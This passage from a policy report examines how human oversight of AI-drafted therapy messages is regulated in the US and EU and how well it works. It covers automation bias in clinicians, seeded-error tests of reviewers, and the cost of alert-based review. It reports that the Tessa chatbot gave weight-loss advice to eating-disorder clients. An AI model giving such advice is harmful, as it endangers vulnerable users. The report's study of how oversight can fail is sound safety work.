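The best reply to Green is that imperfect review can still be worth having, and that this kind may be easier than the kinds he studied. An official can't easily tell whether a computer's estimate of a defendant's risk of reoffending is right. A psychologist who reads a client's exercise and a 250-word reply has much more to go on, and judging such replies is part of her ordinary work. An eating disorder specialist would very probably have stopped Tessa's weight-loss advice. Requiring review also gives the service a clinician who knows the client and can phone her, which is useful even if the drafts are excellent.

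This is a good argument for review by a qualified person who has enough time and can read the client's own words, but a weak one for laws that require only approval. Legislators could meet much of Green's objection by requiring reviewers to read what the client wrote, making services record rejected and edited drafts, and asking for evidence that reviewers catch serious errors. These rules would take services time and money, but a clinic has little basis for telling clients that review keeps them safe if it can't show that its reviewers catch dangerous messages.

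## Medical device and AI rules in the United States and the European Union

The state laws govern who may treat a client, while product law governs what a company may sell, based on what the company intends its software to do and how well it has tested the software. A service has to satisfy both. A Nevada psychologist could not send a drafting tool's messages, however strong the evidence for the tool. In a state where psychologists can send them, the company selling the tool may still need federal permission, even if a psychologist reads every draft.

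### When software is a medical device

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Executive Summary* (2025), software is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease or other condition. The FDA can infer that intention from the maker's claims, the product's design and how the maker distributes it. Software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle is not a device. The FDA chooses not to enforce its rules for some low-risk devices, such as an app that offers people with a diagnosed condition a coping "skill of the day" when their anxiety rises.

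This test gives much the same result as Colorado's self-help exemption. An ICBT programme for social anxiety disorder is a device, but a course on everyday stress probably isn't.

By November 2025, the FDA had authorised fewer than twenty digital mental health devices, none of which used AI. Scott (2025), in *FDA Perspective*, lists several, including Daylight for generalised anxiety disorder and Rejoyn for people who take antidepressants for major depression. A newer example is Motivista, an app for the social withdrawal and loss of motivation that often accompany schizophrenia. Click Therapeutics' *FDA Clears Motivista (CT-155), the First Authorized Treatment for Negative Schizophrenia Symptoms* (2026) reports that symptoms improved by 6.8 points with the app and by 4.2 with a control app (d = 0.36).

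As of 29 September 2026, the FDA had authorised no generative AI product for a mental health condition. Moen (2026), in *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*, checked the agency's list of 1,614 AI-enabled devices and found none. Moen writes for an app maker, but MedTech Dive also reported, after the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. MedTech Dive's statement may be slightly too broad outside mental health, since Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes UpDoc, a device cleared in December 2025 in which a language model handles the conversation while a fixed protocol runs underneath and a clinician supervises.

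### What the FDA's advisers asked for

On 6 November 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with major depression who are not in therapy. The patient in the example had consistently refused therapy but was willing to try software.

Scott told the meeting that the chatbot could miss a crisis, mistake a medical illness for a psychological problem, or give poor therapeutic content. For missed crises, she suggested an escalation plan and automatic detection of emergencies. For the other two hazards, her slide had only question marks in place of safeguards.

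A psychologist who approves each message can deal with much of the third hazard but can do little about the second. A therapist who sees only written exercises is hardly more likely than the AI to notice that an overactive thyroid is making a client anxious. The committee wanted a health professional to evaluate patients thoroughly, including for medical causes, before prescribing the device. A service that automates its weekly messages therefore has another reason to keep the opening interview.

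The committee's demands for evidence go beyond what most of the trials so far have provided. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), members wanted:

- comparisons with something better than a waiting list;
- as few exclusions as possible;
- outcomes beyond the PHQ-9, such as how well people function;
- a count of the safety problems that the device missed;
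- testing in steps, beginning with clinician oversight.

The Therabot trial and the Swedish trial of AI-delivered therapy both used waiting lists as control groups. The Stockholm trial had better comparison groups but excluded people with severe depression. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) says it may be important to show that an autonomous device performs as well as one with human involvement, but none of these trials made that comparison.

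Members thought over-the-counter sale was much riskier than prescription use, and would consider it only for mild depression that a clinician had already diagnosed. They thought a chatbot that diagnosed depression itself would be riskier still, and that one that diagnosed and treated several conditions would be the riskiest. They wanted continuous clinician oversight for anyone aged 21 or under, even with a prescribed device.

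Nicholas Jacobson, who helped create Therabot, warned the committee against rules that allowed only prescription products, partly because so many people already use unregulated chatbots. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research organisation, argued that devices for major depression should not be available over the counter. Requiring a prescription is a safeguard that takes one appointment, which is much less time than months of reading messages, but it excludes people who can't get an appointment.

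One committee member asked how to stop companies from meeting a "human in the loop" requirement with too few staff. Chase Chick, whose company uses licensed counsellors to oversee its app, replied that rules should require enough professionals for the number of users and hold those professionals accountable if they can't keep up. Requiring enough staff would fix a weakness in the state laws that require approval, but holding a counsellor accountable would be unfair if her employer sets her caseload.

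### Autonomy and the consequences of error

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until 19 October. The paper is not guidance and does not change any rules. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency published a discussion paper on AI in 2019 and issued its main guidance only years later.

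The paper proposes judging risk by how independently a function acts and how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* describes four positions on the first scale:

- information that directs nobody to do anything, such as a score for heart disease risk;
- information that directs an action, such as strong advice to seek emergency care;
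- action under a health professional's supervision;
- fully autonomous action.

The second scale can matter more than the first. Innolitics reports that advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks high even though it is only information, while advice on using hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low. The FDA may also rank tools for patients higher because patients can't easily check the answers.

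These examples come from general medicine, so placing ICBT on the scale takes some interpretation. A message that suggests phoning a friend on Wednesday looks like information that directs an action. But these messages are also part of the treatment, so sending one could count as taking a clinical action.

| Oversight arrangement | If the message counts as information | If sending it counts as treatment |
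|---|---|---|
| Review before sending | Directs an action, with the therapist as the user | Supervised action |
| Monitoring after sending | Directs an action, with the client as the user | Between supervised and autonomous, because a clinician can correct a reply but not stop it |
| Alert-based oversight | Directs an action, with the client as the user | Supervised when the software raises an alert, otherwise autonomous |
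| Unsupervised AI guidance | Directs an action, with the client as the user | Fully autonomous |

The treatment column is more useful. The FDA's scale distinguishes levels of supervision only for actions, not for information. If a chatbot's messages count as information, Therabot with staff reading every conversation would rank the same as a chatbot that nobody monitors. The agency could avoid this by classifying therapy delivery as an action or by adding supervision to the information half of the scale.

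The consequences of a mistake also change within a conversation. A client may ask about a breathing exercise and then mention suicide. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) reports that the FDA asked how to apply the scale to conversations that drift from information towards instructions. It would be sensible to judge a therapy chatbot's risk by the most serious conversation it is reasonably likely to have, since nobody can confine it to low-risk topics.

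### Whether "talk to your clinician" is oversight

Human oversight requires that someone be able to see, correct or stop what the AI writes, and a notice telling clients to talk to their clinician doesn't enable that. The FDA's discussion paper treats risk similarly. As Hall Render explains, adding "talk to your doctor" may not make an output less directive if it still tells the patient what to do. Tessa advised at least one user to get professional help in the same conversation where it suggested measuring body fat with calipers.

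Such notices also depend on the client to act. Zuckerman told the committee that patients who avoid therapy are unlikely to heed warnings, and the patient in the FDA's example had refused every recommendation to see a therapist. A self-guided programme may have no clinician for the client to talk to.

A notice can be useful if it appears at the right moment and connects the client to a person. For example, a button could send the conversation to a named therapist, who replies by the next working day. Printing the same advice under every message would probably teach clients to ignore it. The FDA is considering whether to count unnecessary escalation as an error, because it can cause anxiety, waste care and reduce trust.

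### Tests before sale and monitoring afterwards

The discussion paper compares testing a generative AI device to assessing a doctor. Examiners can't test a doctor on every possible patient, so they test a range of skills and then watch the doctor at work. The FDA's "competency" approach would begin with benchmark tests of the finished product rather than the language model alone. Innolitics lists ten areas, including recognising emergencies, staying within the product's purpose, admitting uncertainty and giving consistent answers in long conversations.

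The company would then confirm the results under more realistic conditions. It could run the AI on past cases, run it while hiding its answers from clinicians and patients, use actors as patients, have clinicians judge real cases, or run a prospective study. The FDA does not expect every device to need a prospective study. When there is no single correct answer, the company could compare the AI's answers with those of a panel of clinicians or "a median clinician in practice".

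That comparison suits ICBT messages, but matching the median clinician is a low standard when a client mentions suicide if half of clinicians would miss something important. A product that relies on a therapist's approval should also be tested with therapists reviewing its drafts, because its performance depends partly on whether they notice bad ones.

After a product goes on sale, its maker could repeat the benchmarks, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations and watch for declining performance. The FDA asks whether such monitoring would justify accepting more uncertainty before sale. Innolitics, which helps companies bring AI devices to market, strongly supports this because a study tests one version at one moment, while the product keeps changing. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen argued the opposite at the committee meeting, saying that the FDA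 too often approves products first and evaluates problems later.

The Tessa case gives some support to both. Repeating a set of benchmark conversations after the chatbot's upgrade would probably have revealed the weight-loss advice, while monitoring could have found it only after users had read it.

Monitoring a sample of messages is also a poor way to find rare errors. If a service sends 50,000 AI messages a year, 50 of them dangerous, and clinicians read a random 2%, they will find one dangerous message on average and have about a 36% chance of finding none. Sampling can reveal common problems, such as the AI excusing missed exercises, but a service needs deliberate tests before release to learn how the AI responds to suicidal clients.

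Many products will also depend on a language model that another company can change. The FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily give it confidential information about training, known failures and updates. Device makers could then cite this information in their own applications, but each would still have to prove that its product is safe and effective.

### The TEMPO pilot

The FDA's TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes) pilot lets some companies offer devices before the agency has authorised them. According to the FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026), the agency intends not to enforce certain requirements, such as premarket authorisation, while a participating company collects and reports data on patient outcomes. This approach applies to care under ACCESS, a payment model in Medicare, the federal insurance programme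 mainly for older people. The FDA has not evaluated whether the devices work for the uses in the pilot.

In July 2026, the FDA named only one participant in its digital device pilot, Dexcom, which makes glucose monitors. Two mental health companies joined in August, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot*. SonderMind is creating an app for adults with moderate depression or anxiety to use alongside therapy or medication. Limbic's service, Unpacked, uses generative AI to deliver CBT by telephone to people with significant depression or anxiety.

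Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* reports that the AI sessions last 20 minutes. Limbic said in its press release that clinicians review each patient's progress and session content, receive real-time safety alerts and can take over treatment. This approach combines review after sessions with alerts, as in the Therabot trial. The company planned to launch the service on 27 August.

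How thoroughly the clinicians review the sessions will matter a great deal. A 20-minute conversation contains about 3,000 words, which take roughly 12 minutes to read. A clinician who read every full transcript would save only eight minutes per session over holding it herself, so Limbic has a strong incentive to use summaries or spot checks instead. ACCESS pays for better outcomes rather than the number of sessions, which rewards good treatment but may do little to reward catching a rare danger.

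According to Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2*, the FDA will choose devices for the pilot that pose no serious risk and that their makers intend for treatment under a clinician's supervision, and providers must obtain enhanced consent from patients. The FDA plans to accept up to ten companies in behavioural health. The FDA's decision not to enforce its own rules does not lift state bans, so AI-led therapy calls could still be unlawful in Nevada or Illinois.

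### When European law treats the software as high-risk

The European Union regulates many of these products both as medical devices and as AI systems. Its AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, places the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Under Article 6, software that is itself a medical device is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. Vlaescu and colleagues expect platforms such as Iterapi to be high-risk once they use AI, because they operate in healthcare. That is probably right for many treatment tools, but operating in healthcare does not by itself make a system high-risk.

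Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, whether an outside body must assess software depends on the software's class. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least in class IIa. It is in class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration in someone's health, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. All three classes require outside assessment. Most class I software needs only the maker's own assessment, so it is not high-risk under the AI Act by this route.

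A tool that reads a client's exercise and recommends the next step would probably be at least class IIa, and a chatbot that assesses suicidal clients could be in a higher class. A maker might argue that a program that only delivers exercises does not inform any decision and belongs in class I. If regulators agreed, the high-risk duties would apply to tools that advise therapists but not to some programs that treat clients directly.

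The EU AI Act as adopted applies the high-risk duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but this timetable may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying that date to as late as 2 August 2028. In December, it proposed changing device law so that those duties would no longer apply directly to medical devices.

### What the AI Act asks of overseers

Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system.

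Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system, such as a clinic, to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and give them the support they need. The organisation must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk. A clinic that turns a general-purpose model into its own high-risk treatment tool can also take on the provider's duties.

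Neither article requires a clinician to approve every message. Reviewing messages before sending them would satisfy both articles if the psychologist had enough time and could reject drafts. Monitoring messages afterwards or relying on alerts might also be enough, depending on the risk. Unsupervised guidance would be hard to defend under Article 26, because the clinic would have assigned nobody to oversee the system.

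These duties address several of the problems that Green found in oversight rules. A psychologist who must approve 200 drafts an hour has formal authority but not the support she needs. However, the act sets no maximum caseload and does not specify how many errors a reviewer must catch, so regulators will have to decide what counts as effective oversight.

### What Article 50 asks a service to disclose

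Article 50 applies whether or not a system is high-risk. The act as adopted set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the article applies. Providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. They must give this information clearly and no later than the first interaction. A chatbot like Therabot would therefore need a notice unless it was already obvious that it was AI.

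Article 50 gives less protection to a client whose therapist sends AI-drafted messages. If the therapist reads and sends each message, the AI arguably does not interact directly with the client, so the duty to disclose it may not apply. Article 50 also requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a form that computers can detect, except when the tool only helps with standard editing, but a client reading her weekly feedback would not see the mark. Article 26 separately requires that people be told when AI helps make decisions about them, but it covers a different list of high-risk uses, so it does not apply to a system that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

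The result could differ for a telephone service, because the act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions from biometric data, which can include a person's voice but not the meaning of typed words. A clinic would probably have to tell a client if its AI inferred distress from the sound of her voice. That rule would not require it to tell her if the AI recognised shame in her written exercise.

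## How the oversight arrangements differ and how to measure whether they work

A service can meet a legal duty of human oversight and still have nobody who would notice a bad message. In *Digital Mental Health Research Priorities, Revisited*, Torous (2026) argues that a "human in the loop" is not evidence of safety unless researchers describe who is responsible, what that person can see, when they act and what they have the authority to change. The table compares the main cases on similar points and on what clients knew.

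| Case | Who reads | When | What they see | What they can stop | What clients are told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koko | Another user of the service | Before sending | The post and the draft | Any message | According to Koko, that its bot helped write the message |
| Stockholm trial | A licensed psychologist | Before sending | The draft, at least | Any message | A true or false label, after a warning that labels might be false |
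| Therabot trial | Trained staff and researchers | After sending, usually within about an hour in the first half | Whole conversations | Nothing already sent, but they can contact the user | That people read the messages |
| Limbic's telephone service | A clinician | After sessions, or during one if an alert sounds | Progress, session content and alerts | The rest of a session, by taking over | Providers must obtain enhanced consent |
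| Swedish trial of AI-delivered therapy | A psychologist, if a user flags a reply | After sending | Flagged replies | Nothing already sent | That AI delivers the treatment |
| Tessa after its upgrade | Apparently nobody, until people complained | After sending | Screenshots | Nothing already sent, but NEDA could withdraw the chatbot | That it was a chatbot; NEDA says it did not know about the generative feature |

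Koko and the Stockholm trial have similar entries in two columns of the table, which shows how little we can judge about oversight from the timing of a review alone. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) tries to derive general conditions for effective oversight, and *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists four: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. In an ICBT service, this would mean that the reviewer can block a message, knows enough about the client and the treatment to recognise a fault, is able to concentrate, and wants to find faults rather than clear the queue.

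Koko's helpers could block any message but had no clinical training. The Stockholm psychologist had both the power and the training, but also had a reason to leave the text unchanged. A table can show who has the power to stop a message, but a service has to measure whether its reviewers are still concentrating late in the day.

### How often people miss errors in AI advice

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides automation bias into errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, and errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because the AI did not prompt them to. A reviewer who approves a draft telling a socially anxious client to skip a party makes an error of commission. It is an error of omission if a client hints at suicide, the draft doesn't mention it,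 and the reviewer doesn't phone the client. Omissions are probably harder to avoid, because nothing in the draft looks wrong.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a rating suggested by a simulated AI that the radiologists believed was a new product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system credible, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

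Reviewing a message is more like judging fluent written advice. In 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested how 44 physicians in Pakistan judged such advice. They had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six fictional cases and could consult ChatGPT's advice. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. About 70% of participants consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

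Training evidently didn't stop flawed advice from lowering physicians' scores. Physicians given flawed advice scored 73% on average, against 85% for those given sound advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, averaged over all six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the flawed advice lowered scores by about 28 points on the other three.

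Two other studies are more reassuring. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated whether a tissue sample was above or below a 25% threshold, and then saw AI advice. In 560 assessments, they abandoned a correct judgement 38 times, or about 7%, and corrected a wrong one 29 times. But the AI was right in some of the 560 assessments, so 7% understates how often experts follow wrong advice. Time pressure did not change how often they abandoned a correct judgement, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

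In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations, or invented statements, in 6.5% of an AI system's responses. The researchers concluded that overseeing cardiologists usually identify such errors. But the 6.5% figure is based on the cardiologists' own reports, so it excludes any hallucinations they missed.

None of these studies gives a catch rate that an ICBT service could use. The tasks are too different, and in Dratsch's experiment 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, which is hopefully far more than a therapist would see. Because the pathology experts committed to a view before they saw the advice, a service could try asking reviewers to read the client's exercise and note the main thing the reply should address before they open the draft. It could test this by randomising reviewers, much as *Mitigating Automation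 Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* randomised 72 physicians to test a prompt meant to reduce automation bias.

### What clinicians do with drafted messages

Using AI to draft replies to patients, as medical clinics have done for several years, is closer to ICBT. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro, Handley and colleagues planted errors in such drafts, and clinicians missed some of them.

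*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians at Stanford Health Care used only 132 of 1,570 real drafts. An automatic checker found an average of 0.27 errors per draft among those they used and 0.69 among those they discarded. Clinicians therefore tended to choose better drafts, but the drafts they chose still contained errors, and it is unclear how many of those errors they corrected before sending.

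Some errors were slightly more common in the drafts that clinicians used. Missed escalation, such as not telling a patient to seek urgent care, was more common by 1.1 percentage points. That difference amounts to one or two drafts out of 132, so it is weak evidence, but it fits Chen and colleagues' expectation that a wrong name or a cold tone would deter clinicians from using a draft, while a subtle clinical omission would get past them.

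In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine eye surgeons in India answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery, either from scratch, by editing a draft from GPT-4o, or by telling the model what to change. Other surgeons, who didn't know which method had been used, rated the answers based on drafts as more accurate and complete. They gave 14 ratings of "harmful" to answers written from scratch, 7 to edited drafts and 5 to drafts changed by instruction. Editing took an average of 28 seconds per answer, compared with 52 for writing from scratch.

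A reviewed draft can therefore be better than what a busy clinician would have written alone, even if the review is imperfect. But these questions were general, and the surgeons had no patient's account to check the draft against.

The closest study with therapists is the Danish-led pilot by Lamm and colleagues, but its 54 clinicians rated replies that contained no planted errors. The clinicians occasionally commented that the AI's advice was not challenging enough, a fault worth including among the planted errors in a future study.

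### Planting known errors in the queue

A service can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by running a seeded-error test, which mixes messages with known faults into the ordinary queue and counts how many the reviewers catch. Langer, Lazar and Baum's *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes a choice between checklists, which are simple but may not work, and empirical tests, which take a lot of resources. A seeded-error test is an empirical test that a service has the resources to run. If each planted message takes three minutes to review, reviewing 100 takes five hours, plus the time to write them.

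The test should take place on normal shifts, because a reviewer who catches 95% of errors in a vendor's quiet demonstration may catch far fewer with 80 drafts waiting. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists reasons why overseers fail to notice problems, including poor interfaces, too little time, and gaps in attention, motivation and training. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that the organisation using the AI controls many of these causes, although Article 14 places the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias on the provider.

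A service could build the test by pairing invented client exercises with sound AI replies, then putting one fault into each reply. Some faults should be obvious, such as another client's name. Others should be detectable only by reading the exercise, such as praise for a walk the client never took, silence about a hint of suicide, or approval of a plan to put off an exposure exercise again. Chen and colleagues' list of 59 error types would be a good starting point for choosing faults. *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists* also categorizes errors in AI-rewritten psychiatric notes.

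Several clinicians have to agree beforehand that each fault is serious. The two psychotherapists who rated replies for Rolvien and colleagues often disagreed. One was harsher about certain conversations on suicide and the other about certain conversations on alcohol, so one extra training session might not fix the disagreement. Keeping only the cases everyone agrees on makes the answer key more reliable, but it removes the subtle cases and overstates how well the reviewers perform. A service could score the disputed cases separately.

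Reviewers should know that the service plants errors, but not which messages contain them. The planted share should be small, because a reviewer who expects an error in every third message will read much more carefully than usual. The software must also stop planted messages from reaching anyone, even if a reviewer approves them. A catch should count only if the reviewer stops the message or corrects the planted error, since otherwise an unrelated edit, such as moving a comma, would count.

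### Separating good judgement from caution

The service needs to measure both a reviewer's hit rate, which is the share of planted errors she catches, and her false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound messages she stops. A reviewer who rejects every draft has a hit rate of 100%, but her reviews are useless because they don't separate sound messages from faulty ones.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory to this problem. The theory separates how well someone can tell bad messages from good ones from how ready she is to call a message bad. The usual measure of the ability to tell them apart is

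d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A d′ of 0 means that the reviewer stops good and bad messages equally often, so she might as well be tossing a coin.

Suppose a reviewer catches 70% of the planted errors and wrongly stops 10% of the sound messages. Since z(0.70) is 0.52 and z(0.10) is −1.28, her d′ is 0.52 + 1.28, or about 1.8. A colleague who catches 90% but wrongly stops 30% also has a d′ of 1.8. He is more cautious than she is but equally good at recognising a bad message, so the service could probably get the same result from her by asking her to stop any message she has doubts about.

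How cautious a reviewer should be depends on the consequences of missed errors and false alarms. A cautious reviewer is preferable if a missed error could contribute to a death and a false alarm wastes ten minutes, but may not be if false alarms delay hundreds of clients' feedback by days. For comparing two screen layouts or two training courses, d′ is better than the hit rate alone, because a layout that only made reviewers more nervous would raise the hit rate without helping them tell errors from correct guidance.

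Small tests give only a rough estimate of how many errors reviewers catch. If reviewers catch 35 of 50 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their hit rate runs from 56% to 81%. If they catch 140 of 200, it runs from 63% to 76%. A service with four reviewers would need several months of planted messages to estimate any one reviewer's hit rate with much precision, so it should use early results to judge the system rather than to discipline staff.

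### The cost of stopping an error

Once a service knows what share of serious errors its reviewers catch, it can compare oversight arrangements. For example, a service might send 10,000 AI messages a month, 50 of them seriously wrong. Its reviewers might take three minutes per message and catch 70% of the serious errors.

Reviewing every message takes 500 hours and stops 35 of the 50 bad ones. Suppose instead that software flags 80% of the bad messages and 5% of the good ones, and that flagged messages wait for a reviewer while the rest go out at once. The reviewers then see 40 bad messages and about 498 good ones, and they stop 28 of the bad ones in about 27 hours.

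The alert therefore achieves 80% of the benefit of reviewing every message in about 5% of the time. Reviewing the remaining messages stops seven more errors and takes another 473 hours, or about 68 hours per error. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the errors, since 68 hours is much easier to justify for preventing a message that encourages suicide than for preventing a confusing explanation.

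These results depend heavily on the assumptions:

| Arrangement and assumptions | Messages read | Hours a month | Serious errors stopped, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything; reviewers catch 70% | 10,000 | 500 | 35 |
| Review everything; tired reviewers catch 50% | 10,000 | 500 | 25 |
| Alert flags 80% of bad and 5% of good; reviewers catch 70% | 538 | 27 | 28 |
| Same alert; reviewers catch 85% of the errors they see | 538 | 27 | 34 |
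| Alert flags 40% of bad and 5% of good; reviewers catch 70% | 518 | 26 | 14 |
| Alert flags 64% of bad and 7.5% of good; reviewers catch 70% | 778 | 39 | 22 |
| Review a random 5%; reviewers catch 70% | 500 | 25 | 2 |

Alerts could stop more errors than full review. In the example, one in 200 of all messages is bad, compared with one in 13 flagged messages. A reviewer who sees a problem several times a day will probably stay more attentive than one who sees it twice a week. If reviewers catch 70% of the bad messages that are flagged, alerts stop more errors whenever full reviewers would catch fewer than 56% of all bad messages.

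The opposite risk is a poor alert. The 64% and 7.5% in the table are roughly what Chen and colleagues' checker achieved when identifying the broad type of error in a medical message. Newer models can probably do better, but the 80% in the main example is an assumption that a service would have to test. An alert trained to find mentions of suicide might flag nearly all of them but almost no messages that excuse avoidance, so a service should report the alert's performance separately for each kind of error.

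Reading a random sample of messages is a good way to check an alert, though it stops few errors for the time it takes, as the last row shows. If the service in the main example also read a tenth of its unflagged messages, it would spend another 47 hours a month and stop less than one extra error. Over a year, however, a reviewer would see about 12 bad messages that the software had missed, and the service could use the ones she recognised to improve the software.

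The hours in the table exclude time spent rewriting messages. If full reviewers wrongly stop 10% of the sound messages and spend ten minutes revising each, they add 166 hours a month. Under the main alert, these revisions would add about eight hours. A human guide who spent 15 minutes on each of 10,000 messages would need 2,500 hours, so even full review with many false alarms would take less than a third as long. A service whose alert is untested can therefore start with full review and still save most of that time.

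### Why the edit rate is a poor measure

Another measure is the share of drafts that reviewers change. Services often already have this figure, and it is easy to collect, but it can easily be misread. In *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, the psychologist changed none of the AI's messages, of which there were at most 792 (88 clients over nine weeks).

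If an event never occurs in n independent trials, its rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. With no edits in 792 messages, this psychologist's underlying edit rate is below about 0.4%. If dropout reduced the number of messages to 500, the limit would be 0.6%.

But this is a limit on the rate of edits, not errors. To estimate a limit on errors, the researchers would need to know what share of them the psychologist would have caught and edited, which a seeded-error test would have measured. If it was 70%, the same calculation puts the rate of serious errors below about 0.5%. If it was 10%, the limit rises to 3.8%, or about 30 bad messages in the trial. If she approved everything without reading it, zero edits would be compatible with any error rate.

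The absence of edits is also unusual. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports that clinicians in real clinics needed to edit nearly all the drafts they used. The Stockholm messages may well have needed less editing, since many of the drafts in the review came from older models and dealt with medical questions that depended on a patient's records, but it is still surprising that none were edited.

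More edits don't necessarily mean more errors, either. In Sharma and colleagues' study, surgeons edited 34 of the 144 drafts they could change directly. Across both ways of editing, the researchers counted 63 deletions of unnecessary detail and 27 corrections of wrong or ambiguous content. A model could therefore halve its edit rate by writing shorter answers, without becoming any safer.

The surgeons also left in advice they disagreed with. One would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but he approved a draft that said one week because it was "not completely wrong". *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) distinguishes drafts that need heavy editing, and so add to clinicians' workload, from poor drafts that clinicians send unedited. An edit rate can reveal the added workload, but it makes poor drafts sent unedited look like successes.

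A service should still record each edit, the reason for it and the time the reviewer spent. If a reviewer's edit rate falls from 15% to 1% in a month while the model stays the same, the reviewer may be getting tired, and planting a few errors would help to check whether this is the cause.

### Why ordinary trials can't detect rare harms

Suppose that one client in 1,000 suffers serious harm with human guidance and two in 1,000 with AI guidance. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of clients needed in each group is about

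7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. With 0.001 and 0.002, this gives about 23,500 clients per group, or 47,000 altogether. The Stockholm trial had 263. All 141 trials in the 2026 network meta-analysis of depression treatments had 32,197 participants between them.

The number is so large because doubling a tiny rate adds few cases. Even with 23,500 clients in each group, researchers would expect only about 24 cases of harm in one group and 47 in the other. If half of the clients stopped answering, the researchers would have to recruit twice as many or find out about harms from medical records.

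Ruling out a high rate of serious harm takes fewer people than comparing two low rates. If 3,000 clients complete treatment and none suffers serious harm, the true rate is probably below one in 1,000. But this estimate holds only if the service would have detected any serious harm. Torous notes that digital mental health still has no agreed framework for identifying and reporting adverse events, and wants researchers to define in advance what counts as an adverse event, how they will monitor for such events, and what triggers escalation.

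Planting errors avoids much of the problem because researchers can create as many bad messages as they need. They would need about 120 planted errors per reviewing arrangement to distinguish one that catches 70% of errors from one that catches 85%, or somewhat more to allow for differences between reviewers. But a missed planted error harms nobody, so the test can't show how often a missed real error would cause harm.

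### A sequence of tests

It makes sense to test reviewers with seeded errors first, then run a trial, and then monitor routine care. If reviewers catch only 30% of the seeded errors, the service should fix the review process before enrolling clients, because a trial would mostly measure the AI rather than the human oversight.

The trial could randomly assign clients to AI guidance with staff review before sending, AI guidance with alerts, or the same programme without guidance. Everyone would need the same checks for suicidal thoughts and the same telephone follow-up. Otherwise, a difference between the groups could come from the phone calls rather than from how staff handled the AI's messages.

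The unguided group is included because clients in Stockholm improved about as much without feedback as with it. If that happened again, equal symptom scores under two levels of oversight would be weak evidence about the oversight, and the service would have to justify taking any risk by sending the messages. Detecting a benefit of 0.30 standard deviations over self-help requires complete data from about 175 people per group, which means recruiting about 350 per group if half drop out.

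Showing that alerts are non-inferior to full review is harder, because the margin has to be well below the benefit of guidance itself. With a margin of 0.15 standard deviations, the trial would need about 700 people with complete data in each of the two AI groups.

The researchers should measure errors as well as symptoms. They could store each AI draft and the version the client received, and have clinicians who don't know which oversight arrangement was used judge both. This would show how many serious errors the AI made and how many the overseers removed. No control group would need to receive unreviewed messages, since the drafts show what would have been sent.

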